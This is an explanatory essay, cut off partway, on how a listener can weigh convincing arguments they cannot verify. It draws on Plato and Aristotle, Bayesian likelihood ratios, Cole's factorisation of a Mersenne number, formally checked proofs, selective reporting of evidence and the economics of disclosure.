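# Telling good arguments from merely persuasive ones when you cannot check the claim

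## The problem of arguments you cannot check

People often have to decide whether to believe an argument they cannot check. Jurors listening to a barrister, or patients listening to a surgeon, tend to accept a case that sounds good. Whether they should is an old question in epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief) and the theory of persuasion, since a convincing argument may be evidence that its conclusion is true or only that the speaker is good at arguing.

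### The orator and the doctor

The classic statement of this worry is in Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC. Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, what he teaches. Gorgias answers proudly that he teaches people to persuade judges, councils and assemblies on any subject. If an orator and a doctor competed in speeches before a city's Assembly for the post of physician, he says, you would find that "the physician was nowhere" (in W. R. M. Lamb's translation), and the orator would get the job if he wanted it. Gorgias says the orator would also beat a member of any other profession.

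Socrates gets Gorgias to admit two things. The first is that an orator who persuades the Assembly leaves it with belief, which can be true or false. A teacher of arithmetic also persuades people, but the pupils gain knowledge, which cannot be false. Socrates adds that the orator settles for belief because nobody could teach so large a crowd about such important matters in a short time.

Gorgias's second admission is that the orator would be more convincing than the doctor only to people who don't know medicine, and would lose before people who do. He had first said "to the crowd", and when Plato has Socrates ask whether that means to the ignorant, he agrees. So the orator doesn't need to learn any medicine, only some device that makes him seem to the ignorant to know more than the experts. Socrates later puts the problem more crudely, saying that if a cook and a doctor had to argue before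 a jury of children about which foods are wholesome, the doctor "would starve to death".

Gorgias also says that he used to go with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery. The doctor could not persuade them, but Gorgias could, using only rhetoric. The advice in those cases was presumably good. Yet a patient who finally agreed to surgery had much the same experience as the Assembly that appointed a man with no medical training, because both had heard Gorgias's kind of speech and found it convincing. Neither could tell from that experience whether they had been persuaded to make a good decision or a bad one.

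### Aristotle's more hopeful view

Aristotle, Plato's student, thought the truth had an advantage. He accepts in the *Rhetoric* that the art of speaking equips a person to argue either side of a question, but he says the underlying facts do not support both sides equally well, and that true things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". Another translation, on the digital library Perseus, has "more likely to persuade" for the last phrase, which makes it more clearly a prediction about audiences. He supports the prediction only briefly, saying that people have a sufficient natural instinct for what is true and usually find it. He concludes that when a court decides wrongly, the speakers who had the better case are to blame for arguing it badly, and the same reasoning would blame the doctor who lost to Gorgias.

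The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) distinguishes what rhetoric is from what it is good for. Rhetoric is the art of seeing what might persuade in a given case, and since there may be something persuasive on both sides, it is neutral between true and false. If the truth has an advantage, it has to come from the facts and from the audience's ability to recognise them.

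Aristotle is less optimistic about that ability than his slogan suggests. He says that some people cannot be taught, and that even the most exact knowledge will not easily persuade them. Courts, he adds, decide at short notice, and jurors hear about other people's affairs, listen with partiality, and surrender to one of the litigants instead of judging between them. He also says that the typical audience cannot follow a long chain of reasoning, so the speaker should use few steps and leave out whatever the hearers can supply for themselves. Each of these conditions might shrink the truth's advantage a good deal, but Aristotle does not say by how much.

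Aristotle explains why proofs persuade in a sentence that Dow (2024) translates as "We are convinced most of all whenever we take something to have been demonstrated". Dow argues that the sentence supports reading Aristotle as someone who held rhetoric to standards of good evidence, and that may well be right about Aristotle's intentions. But a listener can take something to have been demonstrated when it hasn't been, and a listener who cannot check the steps is the most vulnerable to this mistake.

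Gorgias and Aristotle could both be correct, because Gorgias is talking about an audience that knows no medicine and Aristotle is talking about what holds for the most part. A listener needs to know how much of an advantage the truth has in the case at hand, and working that out takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Claims, listeners and what "cannot verify" covers

A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, and an *argument* is a claim together with the reasons someone gives for believing it. This definition deliberately includes fallacies. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply it to the textbook example "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", where the claim is that ghosts exist and the reason is the lack of a disproof. The *arguer* is the person or system that makes the argument, and the *listener* is whoever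 must decide whether to believe the claim. The listener's *prior* is the probability they gave the claim before they heard the argument.

A listener may be unable to verify a claim for several reasons, and the ancient examples contain most of them. The Assembly in the *Gorgias* lacks expertise, so its members could examine both candidates all day and still not know which one understood fevers. A juror lacks access to the facts because the event is over and the juror was not there. Socrates' crowd lacks time. Aristotle's hearers face an argument too long to follow. This can happen to experts as well, since someone who could check any single step may be unable to check ten thousand.

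A listener may understand every sentence of an argument, see how each is supposed to lead to the next, and have no objection, but still be unable to confirm that the premises are true or that the arguer left out nothing important.

### How far a convincing argument should move belief

Aristotle came close to the modern treatment with a medical example. He says fast breathing is a sign of fever, but a refutable one, because a man may breathe hard without having a fever. The sign is therefore stronger evidence the less often people *without* a fever breathe fast. If they do it all the time, it is nearly worthless as evidence, however reliably fever causes it.

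Bayes' theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns this into a calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the *likelihood ratio* as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule for revising a belief is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

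Odds here are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Before using the rule, the listener has to settle what the evidence is. If they could check the arguer's premises, the evidence would be those premises. Since they cannot, they have observed only that someone made a convincing argument for the claim, and that is the event to use in the ratio.

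Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 90% chance that they will hear a convincing argument for it. If it is false, there is still a 60% chance, because the arguer is skilled and the subject is obscure. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so hearing a convincing argument should raise the listener's odds from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27%. Even though the argument convinced them, they should believe the claim only slightly more than before.

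If the chance of hearing an argument this convincing for a false claim were 3%, and the other numbers stayed the same, the ratio would be 30. The odds would rise to 7.5 to 1, and the listener should be about 88% confident in the claim.

Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 200 are true, and the listener hears a convincing argument for 180 of them. The other 800 are false. If 60% of the false claims also come with a convincing argument, that adds 480, so 180 of the 660 claims with convincing arguments are true. If only 3% do, that adds 24, so 180 of 204 are true. The table shows the results for rates in between, with the prior fixed at 20% and the chance that a true claim comes with a convincing argument fixed at 90%.

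| Chance of an argument this convincing if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 9% | 10 | 71% |
| 3% | 30 | 88% |

The argument in the top row gives no reason to change a belief, and adding more like it does not help. Hahn and colleagues plot how belief changes when someone with a prior of 40% receives one piece of evidence after another. Belief rises with each piece if the ratio is above one, faster for higher ratios, and stays at 40% if the ratio is exactly one.

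The prior still matters when the ratio is high, because even an excellent argument can leave a very improbable claim improbable. If the listener had started at 1% instead of 20%, the argument with a ratio of 30 would bring them only to about 23%.

Hearing no convincing argument for a claim is also evidence against it, if the listener would probably have heard one were the claim true. With the 90% and 60% figures, hearing none should lower belief from 20% to about 6%. This drop is larger than the rise a convincing argument would have caused, because when convincing arguments are easy to produce, failing to produce one is more surprising.

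### The question a listener should ask

In the two worked cases, the argument could be the same, word for word, and the listener could find it equally convincing. The results differ (27% and 88%) because the chance of hearing such an argument for a false claim differs, and the listener cannot tell what that chance is from how convinced they feel. So besides asking how convincing the argument is, the listener should ask how likely they were to hear one this convincing if the claim were false.

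The form of an argument does not settle whether it is good either. Hahn and colleagues compare the argument about ghosts with the argument that a drug is safe because the *Lancet*, a medical journal, has reported 50 studies that found no side effects. Both arguments rest on a failure to find something, but the second is plainly better. If the drug were harmful, 50 studies would be unlikely to miss it, whereas nobody would have proved that there are no ghosts even if that were true. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) built a general theory on this point in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, and hold that the traditional "fallacies" are patterns of argument whose strength varies with their content.

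The same question clarifies the dispute between Gorgias and Aristotle. If the orator is exactly as convincing as a real doctor would be, the ratio is one and the Assembly learns nothing from his speech. But Gorgias says that the orator *beats* the doctor, which puts the ratio below one. An Assembly that believed him, and knew that one candidate was a doctor and the other an orator, ought to appoint whichever man it found less persuasive. Aristotle's claim puts the ratio above one. Rates of 90% and 60% would be enough to vindicate him, but should barely change a listener's mind, so the size of the effect matters as much as its existence. Experimenters have since measured whether true claims persuade better.

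The arithmetic is easy, but the likelihood ratio is hard to find for an argument. For a blood test, it is the rate at which the test flags sick patients divided by the rate at which it flags healthy ones, and researchers can measure both rates on patients whose condition they have established in some other way. A listener has no such record for arguments. To compile one, they would have to sort many claims into true and false and then see how often the false ones came with a convincing case, but they cannot check the claims. They have to estimate the ratio from what they know about the subject, the arguer and the kind of argument.

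An argument passes the test if a listener would rarely hear one as convincing when the claim is false. Some arguments pass because they can be made only, or far more easily, when their claim is true. We still need to ask which arguments pass, and what a listener should do when they cannot tell whether an argument passes.

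## Arguments that can be made only for a true claim

Arithmetic supplies a clean example of an argument that passes the test. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers of the form 2^n − 1 that he took to be *prime*, meaning that no whole number divides them except 1 and the number itself. His list included 2^67 − 1, which has 21 digits. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that Mersenne was wrong in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903), a paper he read to the American Mathematical Society that October. It ends with two numbers and their product:

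2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

A number that splits up like this is called *composite*. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check Cole's line. The check takes 66 doublings to work out 2^67, then 108 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding, but no number theory. If 2^67 − 1 had been prime, no such pair of numbers would have existed, so Cole could not have written a line that passed this check, however clever or dishonest he was.

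The mathematician Eric Temple Bell later wrote that Cole did the two calculations on a blackboard without saying a word, and sat down to applause. The historian Leo Corry doubts this account in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, because the society's *Bulletin* mentions no silence or applause and printed a paper that explains Cole's method. But the calculations would have been enough to make the argument without any spoken explanation.

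The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had already announced that, by his calculations, 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were both composite. His method tests whether a number is prime without finding any factors, so he had none to show. His readers had to trust that he had made no mistake in a very long calculation. Corry reports an estimate that the calculation for another number of this form took 170 to 300 hours, and Lucas did it only once. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1 but wrong about 2^89 − 1, which R. E. Powers found to be prime in 1911. Lucas's announcement had given readers the same reason to believe the false claim as the true one.

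### Comparing what the arguer could say

A *truth-dependent* argument is one that an arguer can make only, or far more easily, if the claim is true. A *truth-independent* argument is one that the arguer can make about equally well whether the claim is true or false. Both definitions assume that the arguer has the same skill, resources and wish to convince the listener in either case.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more easily an argument can be made for a true claim than for a false one. Suppose a man claims that he spent a certain night in Paris. If he did, there may be an 80% chance that he can show a hotel bill for that date. If he didn't, he would have to forge or borrow one, and there may be a 4% chance that he manages it, so the ratio for the bill is 20. A friend might vouch for him 80% of the time if the story is true and 40% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 2. The man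 can assure everyone that he is honest whether he was in Paris or not, so the ratio for that is about 1.

Whether an argument can be made only for a true claim also depends on exactly which claim it is for. Cole concluded that 2^67 − 1 has precisely two prime factors, which is a stronger claim than that it is composite. Multiplying his two numbers does not establish the stronger claim, because Cole could have written the same multiplication even if one of them had split into smaller factors. A reader who has done the multiplication knows that 2^67 − 1 is composite but is still trusting Cole that both factors are prime.

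### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists call a test of claims *complete* if true claims can pass it and *sound* if false claims cannot. (Logicians use "sound" differently, to mean a valid argument with true premises.) A listener wants both properties, but either is easy to get without the other, since believing every claim is a complete test and believing none is a sound one.

Most tests are sound and complete only to some extent. Soundness makes a pass stronger evidence that a claim is true, while completeness makes a failure stronger evidence that it is false. Suppose a strict test passes half of all true claims and one false claim in a thousand. A true claim is then 500 times as likely to pass as a false one, so a listener who gives a claim a 20% chance should be over 99% confident if it passes. If it fails, the listener should drop only to about 11%, since half of all true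 claims fail too. A lenient test might instead pass every true claim and half of the false ones. Passing that test should raise the listener from 20% to only 33%, but failing it shows that the claim is false.

Asking for two factors is a sound test of whether a number is composite. The test is also complete in principle, since every composite number has factors, but somebody has to find them. Cole first searched the numbers up to sixteen million for a factor of 2^67 − 1 and found none, because the smaller factor is more than ten times that limit. Before 1903, the failure to find factors was only weak evidence that the number was prime.

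A listener may be able to check an argument that they could never have found, because finding it can take far more work than checking it. Pomerance, in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls that even in 1970 mathematicians could barely factor "hard" numbers of 20 digits. Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered* explains that RSA encryption relies on the same imbalance, because a computer can easily multiply two large primes but has great trouble recovering them from the product.

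### Where truth-dependence comes from

Some arguments are truth-dependent because of logic. Cole's argument is one, and so is any correct proof from true axioms, because no false statement has such a proof. The strictest kind of proof is a *formal proof*, which *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines as one in which every inference has been checked "all the way back to the foundational axioms of mathematics".

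Evidence from the world is a less strict source of such arguments. Someone who claims that a supposedly extinct bird still lives on an island can bring one back in a cage. This is very hard to do if the claim is false, though the bird might have come from a private collection. Documents are stronger evidence the harder they are to forge. A successful prediction is stronger evidence the less likely a mistaken forecaster was to make it. If it rains nine days out of ten, someone who knows nothing about the weather can forecast rain every day and be right 90% of the time. A correct forecast of rain therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, even if the forecaster is perfect.

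Cost can also separate true claims from false ones. A seller who promises to pay for five years of repairs expects a small bill if the machine is reliable and a large one if it isn't, so the promise is some evidence that the machine is good. But a seller of bad machines can make the same promise if he is rich, plans to be bankrupt within the year, or mistakenly thinks his machines are good. Costs discourage people from backing claims they *believe* are false, which helps the listener only to the extent that the arguer knows the truth.

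Many true claims have no strong argument of any of these kinds. A woman who says she nearly turned down a job twenty years ago, and told nobody, may be right but have no evidence. A listener who believed only claims with truth-dependent arguments would seldom believe a false claim but would fail to believe many true ones.

### What the listener can recognise

A listener also needs to be able to recognise an argument that can be made only for a true claim. Suppose a mathematician gives a friend with no mathematical training a correct 100-page proof. Nobody could write a correct proof of a false theorem, but somebody could write 100 pages with a subtle mistake on page 63. The friend couldn't tell the two documents apart, so both would be the same evidence to them.

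So both probabilities in the likelihood ratio have to include every argument that the listener could not tell apart from the one they heard. Suppose that if the theorem is true, there is a 30% chance that the friend receives a correct proof and a 10% chance that they receive a broken one. If it is false, there is no chance of a correct proof but a 20% chance of a broken one. An expert who can tell that the proof is correct should be certain of the theorem. An expert who finds the mistake in a broken proof has a ratio of 10/20 and should become less confident. The friend cannot tell a correct proof from a broken one, so their ratio is 40/20, or 2. If they started at 50%, they should end at 67% whichever kind they received.

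Experts can be in the friend's position too. In *Univalent Foundations*, a 2014 lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, Vladimir Voevodsky describes a paper he wrote in 1992–93. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake in 1999–2000, while he was lecturing on the material and the mathematician Pierre Deligne was checking every step. The lemma could not be repaired as stated, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author, which is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct, is "hardly ever checked in detail".

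Listeners can sometimes get better at recognising a proof. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the familiar pyramid stacking, which fills about 74%. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998, partly by computer, but the full proof did not appear until 2006 because the referees had so much trouble verifying it. They checked many of its individual assertions and became strongly convinced that it was correct, but they never certified the whole proof.

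Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, rewrote the proof so that computer programs called proof assistants could check it. The main one, HOL Light, accepts a theorem only if it follows from three mathematical axioms by ten basic rules, and the code that enforces this is only a few hundred lines long. They corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. They say they cannot vouch for the original proof, since they formalised a revised one.

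A sceptical expert can now examine those few hundred lines, confirm that the formal statement is the Kepler conjecture, and run the check. The main part takes about five hours on an ordinary processor, but the hardest supporting calculation takes about 5,000 processor-hours. Hales and colleagues report that experts consider HOL Light extremely unlikely to accept a false theorem unless a user deliberately tampers with it. A listener who suspects the arguer of dishonesty should therefore run their own copy of the program rather than rely on the arguer's.

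Availability and recognisability can combine in four ways:

| | The listener can tell which kind of argument it is | The listener cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **The arguer could make it only if the claim is true** | Cole's factors, shown to someone who can multiply | A correct 100-page proof, shown to a layman |
| **The arguer could make it either way** | A moving documentary, shown to someone who knows that the other side could make one too | A subtly broken 100-page proof, shown to a layman |

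Cole's factors should fully convince a listener who multiplies them. The documentary should have little effect on a listener who knows how easily the other side could match it. The two proofs in the right-hand column should persuade the layman equally.

### Validity, true premises, sincerity and persuasiveness

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, it is valid to argue that every number on Mersenne's list is prime, 2^67 − 1 is on the list, and so 2^67 − 1 is prime. The argument reaches a false conclusion because the list is wrong. The argument "2^67 − 1 is composite, therefore 2^67 − 1 is composite" is valid and its premise is true, so a logician would call it sound. But anyone could have said the same words if the number had been prime, so the argument is truth-independent and should convince nobody. The live bird is strong evidence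 that the species survives on the island, although it is not a valid proof.

True premises are not enough either. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander discusses how tobacco companies funded research into causes of disease other than smoking to draw attention away from cigarettes. The research was accurate, but the companies misled people by choosing which true findings to fund. Asbestos causes cancer whether or not cigarettes do, so the companies could have published the same findings about it either way.

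Even a sincere person can make an argument that could be made whether or not the claim is true. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published what they believed was a proof of an important idea about higher-dimensional structures. The main result was false, and Voevodsky went on believing it until the autumn of 2013. A reader who correctly judged both men to be honest would still have been wrong to treat the theorem as settled. Someone can also make a good argument without believing its conclusion. If a man who thought that 2^67 − 1 was prime had read out Cole's two factors as a joke, he would still have proved that it was composite.

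The same episode shows that an argument that can be made only for a true claim can still fail to persuade. In 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson argued in a paper that Voevodsky and Kapranov's main result could not be true. A genuine counterexample to a theorem exists only if the theorem is false, so Simpson had the strongest kind of argument. But he could not say where the original proof went wrong, and Voevodsky recalls that nobody could be sure whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample. Other researchers stopped using the result but did not openly challenge it. Cole's factors were also a counterexample, to Mersenne's list, but anyone could check them by multiplying.

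### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Alexander's essay is better known for the terms *symmetric* and *asymmetric weapons*. A symmetric weapon works equally well for both sides in a conflict. His main example is violence, because bad people can punch as hard as good ones. He also includes rhetoric, which served both Martin Luther King and Hitler, and documentaries. Health officials can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, but tobacco companies can make one about a man their research saved. If both sides use only symmetric weapons, he says, each should win about half the time, and the good side can at best hope "to win by coincidence". He calls logical debate asymmetric because, when people do it properly, "it can only prove things that are true".

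These ideas are close to truth-independence and truth-dependence but differ in two ways. Alexander writes about "good guys" and "bad guys", which mixes being right with being decent, and decent people are sometimes wrong. He also asks which methods will help the truth win over many years, while a listener wants to judge one argument today. A method that gives the truth a small advantage in every dispute might eventually persuade a whole society and still give the listener a ratio of only 1.1 in any one case.

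Alexander limits his claim that logical debate favours the right side to ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he says these conditions may never occur in real life. They are certainly rare for a listener who cannot check the argument. Such a listener cannot tell whether the arguer has used logic properly, and anyone can use it improperly.

A convincing case can be weaker evidence for a claim when the arguer is clever. Suppose an ordinary arguer can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while a brilliant arguer can do it for 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. A listener who gives the claim a 20% chance of being true should raise that to 60% after hearing a convincing case from the ordinary arguer, but only to about 23% after hearing one from the brilliant arguer. If the two argue in public, the brilliant one will win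 more often, but winning is only weak evidence of being right.

The advantage can even go to the wrong side. The LessWrong wiki entry *Asymmetric Weapons* notes a warning from Davis Kingsley that some methods favour "the bad guys". Alexander raises a similar worry about reason itself in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). On some questions, he argues, the easy arguments mostly point one way and the hard ones the other, so people who think a little more may move further from the truth before they get closer to it. For example, he supports paying members of Congress and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year, which he says would cost about $2 per person and would pay for itself if it led to slightly better decisions. But he expects to be "demolished" if he argues for this on Twitter, because it is much quicker to ask why anyone would give more money to millionaires while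 single mothers go hungry.

His more ambitious example is socialism in Britain around 1900. He says that most leading intellectuals favoured it, and that the first good economic arguments against central planning came about 25 years later. If that is right, a listener at the time who followed the better arguments would have reached the wrong conclusion. Alexander admits that the example works only for readers who already agree that socialism was a mistake, and he invites communists to think of another case. But if the evidence against a false claim has not come in yet, its supporters may have the best arguments available, and the likelihood ratio is then below one.

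Another objection to sorting arguments this way is that few real arguments are purely one kind. The entry *Asymmetric institution* on Issa Rice's wiki lists scientific replication and betting among practices that reward people for being right, but it warns that even these can become corrupt, and that a good reputation in one field may earn people undeserved trust in another. For example, a bettor with an excellent record can use it to support confident claims that he never bets on. His record may be good evidence about the kinds of things he did bet on but almost worthless as evidence about anything else.

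Individual arguments are mixed too. A barrister might show a jury a dated hotel bill and then speak movingly about her client's character. If the bill has a ratio of 20 and the speech has a ratio of 1, together they still have a ratio of 20, even if the speech made the jurors cry. Most of Cole's paper is a technical account of how he narrowed the search, which few people outside number theory can follow. A reader who wants to know only whether 2^67 − 1 is composite can skip that account and multiply the two numbers at the end.

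## How true facts can be selected to support a false claim

A listener can confirm that every statement in an argument is true and still come away believing something false, because the arguer chose which true statements to make. Tobacco companies misled people this way with accurate research they funded into other causes of disease. Cole's argument is an exception, because multiplying his two numbers checks everything it depends on.

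LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines *filtered evidence* as evidence that someone has selected because it supports, or opposes, a hypothesis. The entry adds that such evidence can be highly misleading but is still useful to a careful listener. Most disputed questions have some true facts on each side. By choosing among them, an arguer can often build a case for a claim without stating anything false, whether or not the claim is true.

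### The fact and the choice to report it

In *The Bottom Line*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Various signs hint at which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on a box with a diamond than on an empty one. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Then he lists every sign that favours B above it and leaves out those that favour A.

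The bidding determined the conclusion before the arguer looked for reasons. If the owners can't read the signs themselves, they can learn from the conclusion which owner paid more, but not where the diamond is. Yudkowsky compares the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists all the signs on both boxes and only then writes down an 85% probability that the diamond is in B. Different signs would have led the inquirer to a different number, so the number is evidence about which box holds the diamond.

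A listener who could examine the boxes would ignore the arguer's conclusion and add up the signs. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) considers a listener who can't examine them and hears only from the arguer, who can't legally lie. Each sign the arguer reports is real and does favour B. But if the listener leans a little more towards B every time, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make them believe anything.

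Yudkowsky's solution is that the listener has learned more than the fact. They have also learned that a speaker with a certain way of choosing what to say chose to say it. He illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads (landing heads two times in three) or towards tails (landing heads one time in three). Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. How strongly this favours a heads-biased coin depends on the speaker's rule:

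| How the speaker chose what to report | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the 4th, 6th and 9th flips however they land | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Looks for heads and reports any three | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |

The top and bottom rows are Yudkowsky's. In the top row, each head is twice as likely from a heads-biased coin as from a tails-biased one, so three heads are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely. In the bottom row, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails, which outweigh the three heads. The middle row is closest to the clever arguer's situation. A heads-biased coin gives at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, but a tails-biased coin also does so 70% of the time, so being able to name three heads is only weak evidence that the coin is heads-biased.

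The Monty Hall problem depends on the same point. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for the one with $100,000 behind it, and the host opens another door to show an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room however the host chose that door, but whether to switch depends on how he chose it. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch to the remaining door. If the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, and it happens to be empty, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching is a mistake.

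### One good study out of twenty

Suppose a company wants doctors to believe that a drug works. It has run 20 separate studies, each with a 5% chance of finding a benefit even if the drug is useless. If the drug is useless, the chance that none of the studies finds a benefit is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So the company has about a 64% chance of getting at least one favourable study to show them, without any fraud or error by the researchers.

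Suppose also that each study has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if the drug works (its *power*). A doctor who reads one accurate, favourable paper and takes it at face value will calculate a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16. But if the company was always going to show its best study, the doctor should compare the chances of it having at least one favourable study. That chance is almost 100% if the drug works and 64% if it is useless, a ratio of about 1.6. If the doctor initially gave the drug a 20% chance of working, a ratio of 16 would raise that to 80%, while a ratio of 1.6 would raise it to only 28%.

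The number of studies the company could choose from therefore matters a great deal:

| Studies the company ran | Chance that a useless drug has at least one good study | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 | 21% |

A doctor who knows that there were 20 studies can ask for more than one good result. A useless drug would have at least two good results 26% of the time, at least three 8% of the time, and at least four only 1.6% of the time. A drug that works would have about 16, so its maker could easily show four. If the company had agreed to show four and no more, the doctor would be about 63 times as likely to see four good studies from a drug that works as from a useless one.

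But if the company shows every good study it has, and shows only one, the doctor should be practically certain that the drug is useless, even though that study found a benefit. A useless drug gets exactly one good result in 20 studies about 38% of the time, while a drug that works would do so less than once in a trillion times.

### When the arguer runs out of things to say

Listeners seldom know how many facts an arguer had to choose from, but they can notice when the arguer stops presenting them. In the discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief in the claim should rise steadily while the arguer talks, then fall sharply when the arguer says "Therefore...", because the listener now knows that no more points are coming.

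Suppose an arguer always has one, two or three good points. If his claim is true, the chances that he has one, two or three are 10%, 30% and 60%. If it is false, they are 60%, 30% and 10%. The listener starts out 50% confident in the claim and learns nothing from the first point, because the arguer always has at least one. If he stops there, the listener's confidence should fall to 14%. A second point should raise it to 69%, but if he then stops, it should return to 50%, because having exactly two points is equally likely either way. A third point should raise it to 86%.

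One commenter, Ursus, asked how this could work when every fact a hired arguer reports is bound to favour his side. A listener who could predict that a speech would leave them more confident should be more confident already. In the example, the listener can't predict this. The arguer has a 35% chance of stopping after one point, 30% after two and 35% after three, and the listener's final belief averages 50% across these outcomes, which is where it started.

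Another commenter, g, points out that it matters why the arguer stopped. If lightning kills him just after he announces that the diamond is in box B, the listener should still put the chance that it is there at about 50%, because the arguer never had the chance to run out of points. g also thinks that when the facts heavily favour one side, a clever arguer will try to present them all together. A company with 16 good studies out of 20 would give doctors that total, so a company that describes a single study at length probably doesn't have a favourable total.

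These inferences depend on the arguer being competent. A clumsy arguer may stop because he failed to find the good points, so a weak case from him is less evidence against the claim.

*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) argues that even an argument whose conclusion was fixed in advance provides some evidence, because many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly. Even the doctor in the example should raise their estimate from 20% to 28%. A listener who is easily convinced learns less from such arguments than one who is hard to convince.

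Yudkowsky also warns against using "that was filtered" to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who gets angry at an opposing argument usually knows the subject already, including their own side's best points. They have no reason to think the opponent left out further points in their favour, so they have to accept that the facts the opponent mentioned count against them. Selected facts are most likely to mislead someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side.

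### Forcing the facts out by reading silence as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a result that gives conditions under which filtering fails completely. Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely. The seller knows the number and can either prove it with a certificate, which cannot be forged, or say nothing. Buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be on average.

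If every seller stays silent, buyers expect a quality of 5.5. A seller whose product is a 6 or better would get more by showing the certificate, so those sellers show it. But buyers can work this out, and they now expect a silent seller to have a product between 1 and 5. That lowers the price for silence to 3, which makes it worthwhile for sellers with a 4 or a 5 to speak up too. The reasoning continues until nobody worth hearing from is silent:

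| Quality of the silent sellers | What buyers expect from silence | Who would now do better by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Only the seller with the worst product has no reason to disclose its quality, so buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has the worst product. Buyers therefore learn the quality of every product, even though no law requires disclosure and every seller would like buyers to overrate his product. Economists call this process *unravelling*. The doctor could apply the same reasoning to the drug company by assuming that any study it did not show had failed.

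The result holds only under several conditions, which many arguments fail to meet. The listener must know that the arguer has the evidence, and be able to tell real evidence from fake. Showing the evidence must take little or no money or effort. The listener must also know which conclusion the arguer favors, since otherwise they can't tell what the worst assumption would be. And they must notice that something is missing and reason correctly about why. A patient who has never heard of a side effect won't notice that a salesman failed to mention it.

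Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the arguer may have no evidence. Suppose there are 20 sellers, two at each quality from 1 to 10, and one of each pair has a certificate. The ten without certificates have to be silent, and their average quality is 5.5. Sellers with certificates for a 1, 2, 3 or 4 can hide among them. The silent group then has 14 members with an average quality of 4.6, so a seller with a certificate for a 5 does slightly better by showing it.

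Buyers' estimate of 4.6 is right on average for the silent sellers, but it is 3.6 points too high for the worst product, and buyers can't tell which sellers are hiding something. Even if only one in ten sellers lacks a certificate, sellers whose certificates show a 1 or a 2 can still hide them, and buyers should expect a quality of 2.9 from silence instead of 1. An arguer with unfavorable data can therefore benefit from saying "We have no data on that," as long as the claim is sometimes true.

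### Whether people read silence correctly

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the disclosure result in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. The participants' instructions describe 45 rounds, with payment in cash.

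The game met the conditions for unravelling. Every sender had the information, could reveal it for free, and wanted the receiver to guess high, and the receivers knew all this. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should have revealed it, and receivers should have taken silence to mean a 1.

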